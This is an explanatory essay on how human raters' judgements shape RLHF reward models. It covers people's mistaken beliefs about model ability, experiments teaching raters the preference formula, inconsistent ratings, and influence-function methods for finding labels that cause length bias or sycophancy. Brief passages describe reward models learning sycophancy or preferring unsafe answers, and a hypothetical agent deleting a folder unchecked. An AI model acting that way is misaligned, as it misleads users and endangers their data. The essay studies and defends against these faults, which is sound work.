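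People make similar mistakes with text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people saw answers from three language models, with the models' explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, they were generally overconfident in the models. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they had more confidence in the correct one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes, which may be one reason raters who care about correctness end up rewarding length.

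People have to generalise from the answers they have seen to judge what a model will do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define the human generalisation function as what a person believes about a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. They collected 18,972 examples by asking participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, showing them how it had answered a different question, and letting them revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

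Some of the revisions would make sense for a human but not for a language model. For example, people who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but one version of Llama-2 got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs would help someone decide when to rely on a model. They scored eight models, using a program trained on the survey in place of people. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, but worst for a user who needs to be 99% confident, for whom wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones. In the 99% case, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so I wouldn't read much into the exact order.

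 The more important result is that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make it easier for cautious users to know when to trust it.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and people have had more practice with language models since, but practice may not help much. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia had 300 people make a series of economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2025).

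| Choice | People's average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a risky gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems that people had also faced themselves, their average prediction of the model's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected the model to give about 3.5 more. He and colleagues found no evidence that experienced users made more accurate predictions.

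These were predictions about a model's inclinations, not its skill. The belief-based formula depends on how the rater expects the model to act, which involves both. If raters assume the model is like them when they don't know how it will behave, cautious raters will expect a more cautious model than bold raters will. An algorithm like Marklund and Van Roy's would then have to learn a separate set of expectations for each rater.

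Experts may be better at predicting what a model can do in their own field. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Expertise about people may help less. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models to simulate people that a model may define a concept such as metaphor correctly and still fail to recognise examples of it.

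### Showing raters the current model

Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers could tell raters about the agent's known limitations. They also suggest collecting ratings in rounds and showing raters how the current version behaves before each round.

Some evidence supports telling people about an AI's limitations. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who labelled items with an AI's help did better in two of three tasks when they were given descriptions of how the AI behaved on certain groups of items. Leaving people to draw their own conclusions from the AI's behaviour may be less effective. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

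The second suggestion could help even though Anthropic and Meta already gave raters answers from new versions of their models, because the answers that raters compare aren't always typical. When Anthropic used a reward model to select the replies, for instance, raters would have got the impression that the model usually wrote better replies than it did. A separate random sample would correct that impression.

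The researchers distinguish truthful calibration, in which raters see a representative sample of the model's behaviour, from manipulation, in which someone selects the sample to steer the ratings. For example, a company that wanted a cautious car could show every rater the crash. Even a random sample can mislead raters. If a model fails on 2% of prompts, a random sample of 20 answers contains no failures about two times out of three, and a rater who does see a failure may think failures are common. Developers could reduce both problems by also showing raters the failure rate for each topic, measured over thousands of prompts.

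The timing of the sample is harder to fix, because in the theory raters should ideally have beliefs about the agent after training, but the sample shows the agent before it. The two may be nearly the same late in a project. Early on, raters who have just watched a clumsy car might choose cautious clips for a car that will soon be able to overtake safely, and in the simulation the worst mistake was to underestimate a perfect agent. As Dandekar and colleagues point out, a sample from any stage is informative about current ability, but raters also need to know how much the developer expects the model to improve.

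The researchers suggest that meeting each new version may also show raters how their preferences influence the model. People seem to be worse at learning this than at judging what a learner can do. Ho and colleagues' participants judged their dog's ability well but didn't notice that their rewards had no effect on it. Similarly, a rater could know exactly how often a model gets drug doses right without knowing what will happen if they vote for a response that refers the user to a pharmacist. The model might start doing this only for questions about doses, for every medical question, or even for vitamins in a recipe. A developer can show raters what a model can do just by running it, but to show them what a rating will change, the developer has to train a second version with that rating and compare the two, or find a way to estimate the difference.

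## Teaching raters how the algorithm reads their choices

Explaining to raters how the algorithm will interpret a choice takes much less work than showing them what the choice will change. The interpretation is set by the preference model, which the developer picks in advance and applies to every rating, so one explanation can serve a whole project. Raters who understand it still can't predict how the trained model will behave, but they can answer the question that the algorithm treats their choices as answering.

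Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the formula the algorithm uses to interpret them. They ran five experiments with simple driving games. Researchers who notice a mismatch between people and a formula usually look for a better formula instead.

### Two scores for the same path

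In these games, people compare two short paths that a vehicle takes across a grid. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the path with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards along it. Another possibility is that people prefer the path with less regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best possible score from the start − (partial return + best possible further score from where the path ends)

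This version of the formula holds when every move has a predictable result. Regret is similar to the advantage that Dandekar and colleagues used, except that it is calculated as if the car will drive perfectly after the clip, rather than as the rater expects the trained car to drive.

In an example from the paper, each move costs one point, a coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50 and ends the game. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. On one path, it drives three moves away from the goal and finds the only coin on the third. On the other, it drives three moves towards the goal.

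| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of three moves | −3 | −3 |
| Coins | +1 | 0 |
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible further score | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret (the best score from the start is 45) | 5 | 0 |

With these numbers in the usual sigmoid, the partial-return formula predicts that people choose the coin path 73% of the time, while the regret formula predicts less than 1%.

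Suppose a person chooses the direct path because it leads to the goal, but the algorithm assumes the choice was based on partial return. Both paths contain three moves, so under this assumption they differ only in the coin. The algorithm infers that the person dislikes coins and lowers the value it assigns to them. An algorithm that assumes regret can instead attribute the choice to the value of the goal.

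Even without instruction, people in these games tend to choose more as the regret formula predicts than as partial return predicts. Partial return remains popular because it is easier to compute. An algorithm that assumes regret has to recalculate the best possible future score whenever its estimate of the rewards changes.

### Changing the screen, the training and the question

Participants first learned the scoring by driving around practice maps. The main game also had roadblocks, brick roads that took away more points, and a sheep. Hitting the sheep ended the game and lost the player 50 points. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a quiz about the rules or who ever preferred a path that hit the sheep to one that didn't. The learning algorithm received only people's choices and had to infer the rewards from them.

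This set-up let the researchers measure rating quality in two ways. First, they measured how well people's choices fit the assumed preference model, including the percentage of choices that favoured the path the target formula scores higher (the "match" columns in the table). Second, they trained an agent on the inferred rewards and counted its driving as near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from the average score of random driving to the best possible score.

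| What the researchers changed | Target formula | People, changed and control | Match, control | Match, changed | Agents, against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
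| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

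In the first experiment, one group saw each path's partial return while choosing, another saw its regret (labelled "opportunity cost") and the two scores used to calculate it, and the control group saw only the paths. The researchers asked all three groups "Which shows better behavior?" and didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. People still followed the numbers, and their choices fit each formula significantly better (p < 0.01).

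A developer can't normally provide this display, because it requires knowing the rewards that the ratings are supposed to reveal. A developer could show raters the reward model's current scores instead. But people in this experiment moved towards whichever number they saw, so raters would probably move towards the reward model's scores, even where those scores are wrong. For example, if the reward model favoured long answers, the new ratings would probably favour them too.

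The training experiment is closer to something a company could do. People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, called the "score so far" and the "biggest possible final score" in the training. They practised on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on the last 12, and were warned against using the other quantity. They then rated 50 new pairs with no numbers on the screen. Training improved the fit to both formulas (p < 0.01).

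The researchers also changed the question for the trained groups. They asked people trained towards partial return which path had the highest score so far, but asked the control group which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the changed question.

In the third experiment, people had the same lessons but then rated paths in a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth and the rewards are different. Training towards partial return carried over to the new game, but training towards regret didn't.

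Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The regret group also rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they had learned (4.6 versus 6.0). Both differences are statistically significant, but 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. The researchers also suggest that training had less room to improve the fit because people without training already chose much as the regret formula predicts. This explanation seems at least as likely.

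The last two experiments changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move them towards regret but had no significant effect.

The final experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. This randomness makes regret differ from a third quantity, the change in expected return. For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs one point and has a 1% chance of paying 50, so buying it loses half a point on average. The regret of buying it is 0.5 whether it wins or loses, because the decision was equally poor. The change in expected return is +49 if the ticket wins and −1 if it loses.

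The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would encourage people to judge paths by the change in expected return. The question had no significant effect on how well people's choices fit that formula, but it significantly improved their fit to the regret formula. A company that rewords its question should check what the new wording does, since even researchers who had thought carefully about their wording did not get the effect they expected.

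The small groups make all these results less certain than the p-values suggest. In the training experiments, the tests compared several hundred choices from each group, but only ten people per group made them, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The researchers also excluded many people, sometimes unevenly across groups. In the first training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. In the first question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60 people. The conclusions about the agents come from comparing graphs, without a statistical test.

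### A better fit and a worse driver

Training people towards partial return made their choices fit the formula much better, but agents trained on the inferred rewards were less likely to drive well than agents trained on the control group's choices. The researchers write in their conclusion that all the training interventions led to better rewards, but in their summary of the results they mark this one as going in the wrong direction.

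The problem probably lay partly in the pairs that people rated. Most pairs contained two paths of three moves each. Suppose the algorithm wrongly adds two points to every move, so that a move earns one point instead of losing one. Both paths gain six points, so the difference between them doesn't change, and neither do the predicted choices. But an agent trained on these rewards can earn points forever by driving around, and has less reason to reach the goal. Choices can reveal this mistake only when one path ends the game early and so has fewer moves, which was true of only 72 of the 500 pairs. When the researchers added 50 artificial choices between a path that reached the goal early and one that didn't, agents drove well more often.

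The regret formula doesn't have this problem, and people who choose by regret don't seem to either. Even when the algorithm assumed partial return, it inferred good rewards from the choices of people trained towards regret. Drawing on earlier work by some of the same researchers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that mistakes regret for partial return learns how good a decision each move is. An agent can drive well by following these scores, although they aren't the rewards that people had in mind. If so, a developer who used the simpler algorithm on this set of pairs would have got a better driver by teaching raters regret, even though the algorithm assumed partial return.

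The spaceship experiment had the opposite result. Training raters towards regret didn't change how well their choices fit the formula, but the agents still improved. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion about this, but the fit was clearly an unreliable guide to how the agents would drive.

### What the rater wants and what the rater reports

A developer could also achieve a perfect fit while learning nothing about what people want. Suppose the developer tells raters to always choose the longer answer and uses an algorithm that assumes they do. The algorithm would predict every choice correctly, but the developer would learn only that the raters had followed instructions.

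Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that they are trying to change only how a person turns the rewards in their head into choices, not the rewards themselves. On this view, a rater who chooses the coin path because it has the higher score so far is reporting only that its score is higher, not that the path is better. An algorithm designed to interpret choices this way can use many such reports to infer what coins, moves and goals are worth to the rater. By contrast, a company that tells raters to choose by length has replaced their values with its own.

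The reply works in principle, and the experiments give it some support. One concern was that training only improved people's understanding of the scoring. If so, the researchers argue, the choices of the group that understood the scoring best should have fitted both formulas best. Instead, each formula best fitted the choices of the group trained towards it, and the choices of people trained towards partial return fitted the regret formula worse than the control group's did. Better understanding of the scoring does not easily explain this. However, training towards regret may also have improved people's understanding, since far fewer people in that group failed the checks.

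But the experiments can't show that training leaves people's own values unchanged, because the researchers supplied the values. Participants had memorised that a coin was worth one point and the goal 50, and the lessons gave them no reason to change those numbers. Someone comparing two essays has no such list of point values to follow. Practice with feedback also requires correct answers, and the developer would have to decide what those were for essays, so raters could learn the developer's preferences along with the formula.

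Participants' own opinions suggest that training can also lead people to choose paths they don't think are better. The researchers told people that the path with the higher taught quantity was always better, then had them rate how often they agreed, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). In the first training experiment, the average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so people trained towards partial return were evidently often choosing paths they didn't think were better. An algorithm that assumes partial return can take this into account, but the ratings will be misleading if the developer later reuses them with another algorithm or publishes them as a record of what people prefer.

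The reply could be tested on something people care about, such as how an assistant should plan their holidays. Researchers could train half of the raters to use a formula, build one assistant from each half's ratings, and let everyone choose between the two without knowing which was which. If the training changed only how people report their wishes, both halves should like the same kinds of plans, and the trained half's assistant should satisfy both halves at least as well as the other one.

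### Ratings as answers to a survey

This reply also assumes that raters have settled values. Yet Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves write that judgements collected for RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. If people form their preferences partly in response to the question, a new question may change what they want as well as how they report it.

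*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) develops this view from research on opinion polls. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question often changed almost at random between interviews. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness. Later experiments showed that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

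Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artefact comes from a misunderstanding or a lapse of attention. A genuine preference stays much the same across occasions and wordings. They accept that many ratings are genuine, especially when one answer is clearly better.

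They looked for the other types in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, some people scored an identical answer from the same model more than once. In 44 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

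| Type | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 |

These counts don't show how common each type is among all ratings, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases and classified them by hand. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine a reason to care about the answer. Someone who gave a greeting 10 points may have been annoyed by the rest of the conversation, or may have misclicked.

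It is also unclear how often people contradict themselves. In the main analysis, 20% of similar pairs in PRISM received scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but a much larger set of pairs, the share was about 55%.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, shows the effect of wording more directly. In it, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Seven pairs of requests were similar enough to compare, and the researchers judged three of these pairs equivalent. On those three, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

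For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences mostly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so a reward model trained on many such scores would learn to treat one wording as more dangerous. However, a single researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between telling someone to ignore alarms and telling them to suppress a shutdown.

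In the paper's most striking result, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But the calculation repeatedly draws panels of only five raters, whose verdicts are unstable anyway. Keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but keeping only the less consistent half also changed it on 11.

The measure of inconsistency is questionable too. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each rater's scores varied among requests on the same theme with how much they varied among randomly chosen requests. Someone who scores mild requests about theft at 10 and serious ones at 90 could count as inconsistent by this measure, though they may be paying closer attention than someone who scores every request about theft at 80. The more "consistent" raters also scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and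 the measure doesn't show whether their stricter judgement is more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Their simplest proposal, which is still worth adopting, is to repeat 5% to 8% of items, at least 20 items apart, and check whether raters give the same answer both times. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer who teaches raters a formula could use the repeats to see whether the lessons make their choices more stable.

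More stable choices wouldn't necessarily be more genuine, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out in another context. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Raters with no preference between two paths could also choose consistently by applying a rule about partial return. The training would then have given them a preference, or something the algorithm can't distinguish from one, rather than changed how they report one.

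### Single answers and long tasks

Teaching raters the difference between partial return and regret would not help with most chatbot comparisons. There is no further score to add after a complete answer, so the two formulas predict the same choices between two complete answers to the same prompt. Similarly, the rater's beliefs dropped out of Dandekar and colleagues' formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual way of training language models on human preferences can be derived from either formula.

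More generally, the experiments show that the question raters are asked can change their ratings even when the answers stay the same. A company that asks "Which answer is more helpful?" could reduce some of the confusion by saying what it means by "helpful", without having to explain the algorithm.

When raters compare excerpts from a long task, the formulas can disagree. Suppose two coding agents have each worked for an hour on a program with many failing tests. The first has made two tests pass with quick fixes, and the rater gives it a 30% chance of eventually repairing the whole program. The second has found the underlying fault but hasn't yet made any test pass, and the rater gives it an 80% chance. If each test is worth one point and a full repair is worth ten, the totals are:

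| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far | 2 | 0 |
| Expected further points | 3 | 8 |
| Expected total | 5 | 8 |

If raters judge by partial return, they should choose the first agent 88% of the time. If they judge by expected total, they should choose the second 95% of the time. If the algorithm assumes partial return, a rater who sensibly prefers the second agent would teach it that passing tests is bad, just as the driver in the earlier example taught it that coins are bad. Unlike the score so far, the expected total also depends on what the rater believes about the agent's abilities.

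Luck can also affect the outcome of a long task. An agent might delete a folder without checking what is in it, and the folder might turn out to be empty. The deletion did no harm, but the agent still shouldn't do it again. Raters told to choose "the better attempt" have to decide for themselves whether to judge the result or the decision, and different raters will probably decide differently.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of ratings for separate formulas. For the coding agents, a developer could ask some raters which agent has achieved more so far and others which has made better decisions, then interpret each set with the matching formula. The second question is harder to answer by calculation, as the tired participants in the spaceship game found. But people seem to judge decisions fairly well by intuition, and the researchers think lessons that build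 on that intuition might work better than lessons in arithmetic.

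## Calculating the effect of a rating before training on it

Raters can learn how an algorithm interprets all their choices from one lesson, but a preview requires a separate prediction for each choice. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calls the difference between training with and without one rating the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for each of 15,000 comparisons would take 15,000 extra training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate these effects from a single trained model.

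In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the technique to find ratings that make a reward model worse. They also hope it can help raters improve, which would be the purpose of a preview.

### The calculation

The calculation starts with the gradient of the loss on the rated comparison. The gradient has one number for each weight in the reward model, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss.

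To tell whether that movement is good, the developer needs a validation set, a small collection of comparisons whose answers it trusts and doesn't train on. The gradient of the loss on this set shows which movements of the weights would bring the reward model's answers closer to the trusted ones.

The Hessian is a table of numbers that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Where the other ratings already hold a weight firmly in place, the curve is steep and one more rating moves the weight only a little. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian accounts for this:

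influence = −(gradient on the validation set) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient on the rated comparison)

A rating has positive influence if giving it more weight would raise the loss on the validation set, so negative influence is better.

The toy reward model from the start scores only correctness and length. The rater chose a correct 300-word answer over a wrong 100-word one. Suppose the validation set contains a single pair, and the trusted choice is a correct 100-word answer over a wrong 400-word one. Both weights are still zero, so the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the gradient for each pair is −0.5 times the difference in correctness and length between the chosen and rejected answers.

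| | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Rated pair, chosen minus rejected | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient on the rated pair | −0.5 | −1 |
| Validation pair, chosen minus rejected | 1 | −3 |
| Gradient on the validation pair | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| The two gradients multiplied | 0.25 | −1.5 |

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix keeps the arithmetic simple because it leaves the gradients unchanged. The products add up to −1.25, and the minus sign in the formula makes the influence +1.25. So the rating makes the reward model worse on the validation pair, even though the rater chose the correct answer.

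The estimate is close to the real effect of training. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, it predicts that the loss on the validation pair will rise by 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. The real step raises the loss by 0.133, from 0.693 to 0.826.

Using a real Hessian can change the result considerably. One example is the Hessian averaged over the first rating and that of the second rater, who preferred a correct 100-word answer to a wrong 300-word one. The answers in each pair differ more in length than in correctness, so the loss curves four times as steeply along the length weight as along the correctness weight. With this Hessian, the first rating's influence falls from 1.25 to 0.5, which is still harmful.

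### Which answers the developer trusts

If the first rater had dishonestly picked the wrong answer, the influence would have been −1.25. A preview based on this one validation pair would therefore have recommended the wrong answer.

The error comes from the validation set, where the better answer is also the shorter one. Suppose the developer adds a second pair, in which the trusted choice is a correct 400-word answer over a wrong 100-word one. The rating's influence on that pair is −1.75, so its total influence is 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5. The honest choice now counts as helpful, although the rating and the reward model haven't changed.

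Min and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a realistic test. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and, in a random fifth of them, flipped the label wherever people had preferred the shorter answer, which changed 6.56% of all labels. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17% of labels to favour sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each dataset and checked whether the flipped labels had the most harmful influence.

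They report the results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly picked flipped label is scored as more harmful than a randomly picked unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Bias | Validation set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer | 0.800 |
| Length | Pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer | 0.202 |
| Length | 145 pairs with a shorter preferred answer, from another dataset | 0.620 |
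| Sycophancy | 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic answer | 0.711 |

The simpler statistical methods tested reached about 0.6. Influence functions also detected more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o at the same false alarm rate.

The 0.202 is almost exactly as far below 0.5 as 0.800 is above it, so the method separated the two kinds of label about equally well with either validation set, but in opposite directions. This suggests that the influence scores mostly tracked whether a rating favoured length. The researchers' choice of validation pairs determined whether favouring length counted as harmful. With both kinds of pair in the validation set, the method still detected the bias, though less well.

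A developer who already suspects a particular bias needs only a small validation set, since performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. But the pairs have to resemble the training data, as the drop to 0.620 shows. The developer also has to know what to look for, whereas a preview is most valuable for effects nobody has thought of.

### Labels that are harmful and labels that are wrong

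The method would be less useful in practice than its AUC of 0.80 suggests, because flipped labels are rare. When the threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, the method also flagged about a third of the others. In a dataset of 15,000, only roughly 800 of about 5,500 flagged labels would be flipped, so a rater who saw a warning for each flagged label would learn to ignore the warnings.

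The scores are more useful for picking out the worst cases. Min and colleagues ran the method on Anthropic's original labels and took the 100 with the most harmful influence, along with 100 random ones. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the pairs again without seeing the labels. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 most harmful labels and 13 of the random ones. With the validation set for sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

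So influence functions can direct a reviewer to labels that are much more likely to be wrong. But the reviewers agreed with 38 of the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful for length, and called another 15 ties. Some of these may be like the toy rating, where the rater made the right choice but the model learned the wrong lesson from the pair. Telling those raters they were wrong would be unfair, and might teach them to choose worse answers. The developer should change the pair instead, for instance by having someone shorten the chosen answer.

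Min and colleagues also tested how acting on the scores changes the reward model. They reversed the most harmful labels in the dataset biased towards length and trained again. Accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer rose from 50% to 64%, and accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred answer fell from 45% to 38%. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy went from about 47% to 49%, no better than chance. The reward model trained on the original labels also got only about 49%, so either these models had learned very little about what people preferred or the published figures contain an error.

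The results for sycophancy look better, with overall accuracy rising from about 64% to 70%. But the researchers measured part of this gain on the same 171 pairs they had used to decide which labels to reverse, so the gain would probably be smaller on new pairs.

### Alice and Bob

Min and colleagues then tried to use influence scores to improve a rater's judgement. They simulated an expert, Alice, who has time to label only 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Each simulated rater computes a weighted sum of an answer's scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which real people had assigned in a public dataset, and chooses the answer with the higher total. Alice and Bob differ only in the weights they use.

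Alice gives correctness a weight of 1.04 and verbosity −0.33. In one of his five versions, Bob gives correctness 1.1 and verbosity 3. Suppose two answers are equal except that the first scores one point higher on correctness and two points lower on verbosity. Alice prefers the first by 1.04 + 0.66 = 1.70, while Bob prefers the second by 6 − 1.1 = 4.9.

The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated how each label affected the model's loss on Alice's labels. They split Bob's labels into a more harmful and a less harmful half, then used a standard classification algorithm to find the weights that best separated the two, which became Bob's new weights. His agreement with Alice, which had started at about 73%, rose by 15.8%. Two simpler methods of choosing the harmful labels made Bob's labeling worse.

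The study used no human raters, and a person would find the task much harder than Bob did. Bob's update used all 8,218 influence scores and the exact quality scores of every answer. A person would have to read some of the flagged comparisons, notice that the chosen answers were mostly long-winded, and care less about length. Real raters might also disagree with the expert about how correct an answer is, whereas Alice and Bob always agreed on that. Min and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for experiments with people.

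In the simulation, the guidance improved Bob's labels by 15.8%, measured by agreement with an expert, but it improved the accuracy of the reward model trained on them by only 2.2%. The researchers didn't train a language model with it.

### Where estimates of influence fail

Min and colleagues trained about 42 million parameters in their reward model, so a full Hessian would have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They approximated it, and also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They warn that the error may grow with the size of the model, and nobody can measure it, because computing the exact answer is infeasible for a language model.

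*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled a different approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found its estimates competitive with those of methods that need much more computation. This shows that a developer can do the calculation on a large model, but not that the result predicts what the model will do.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame the approximation of the Hessian and the formula's assumption that the weights have settled, since developers often stop fine-tuning before then. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, a better approximation wouldn't be enough, because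 the formula would still be predicting from changes in the weights.

Other results are better, and success seems to depend on the task. *Influcoder* (2026) reports that influence methods consistently beat simpler ones at finding toxic training examples and at tracing a factual claim to the text that supports it. Methods that compare a model's internal activations can do better than influence methods at larger scales when the task is choosing training data to improve a general ability. Forecasting the effect of a rating would sometimes resemble the easier tasks ("does this choice teach the model to be rude?") and sometimes the harder one ("does this choice make the model more helpful?").

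Min and colleagues' scores also describe only the reward model. A small error in that model can grow when a developer uses it to train a language model, as the toy example showed.

A developer who uses DPO has no separate reward model, and can calculate a comparison's influence on the language model itself. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how to do this for a specific fault. The researchers trained a small add-on to the model on 5% of the comparisons, then wrote a validation set of 150 pairs in which the "preferred" answer was the harmful one. Comparisons that push the model towards those answers teach the fault. Asking whether a rating teaches a specific fault is much clearer than asking whether it helps, but again the developer has to name the fault first.

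### Reading the preferences in a whole dataset

Another approach is to describe what a whole set of ratings favours, without naming a fault in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and ran it on seven public datasets.

The tool converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, using about four for each pair. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and briefly describes the feature, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

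| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features predict which answer people chose with an AUC of 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same comparisons reaches 0.766. That is respectable for a description a person can read, but it measures how well the tool explains existing ratings, not how accurately it forecasts a trained model's behavior.

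Movva and colleagues checked one forecast. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, strongly disliked refusals, even when the other answer was unsafe. This suggested that a reward model trained on the data would prefer unsafe answers, and it did. On the safety questions of a standard test, it picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels in which the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy on those questions rose to 46.2%, and other abilities didn't measurably change.

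This is good evidence that a description of the ratings can reveal an important effect before training, but it is a single, unusually blatant case. The check also went no further than the reward model. A preview might not have changed the ratings, because some of these users presumably wanted the unsafe answer and would have been happy to learn that their votes made such answers more likely.

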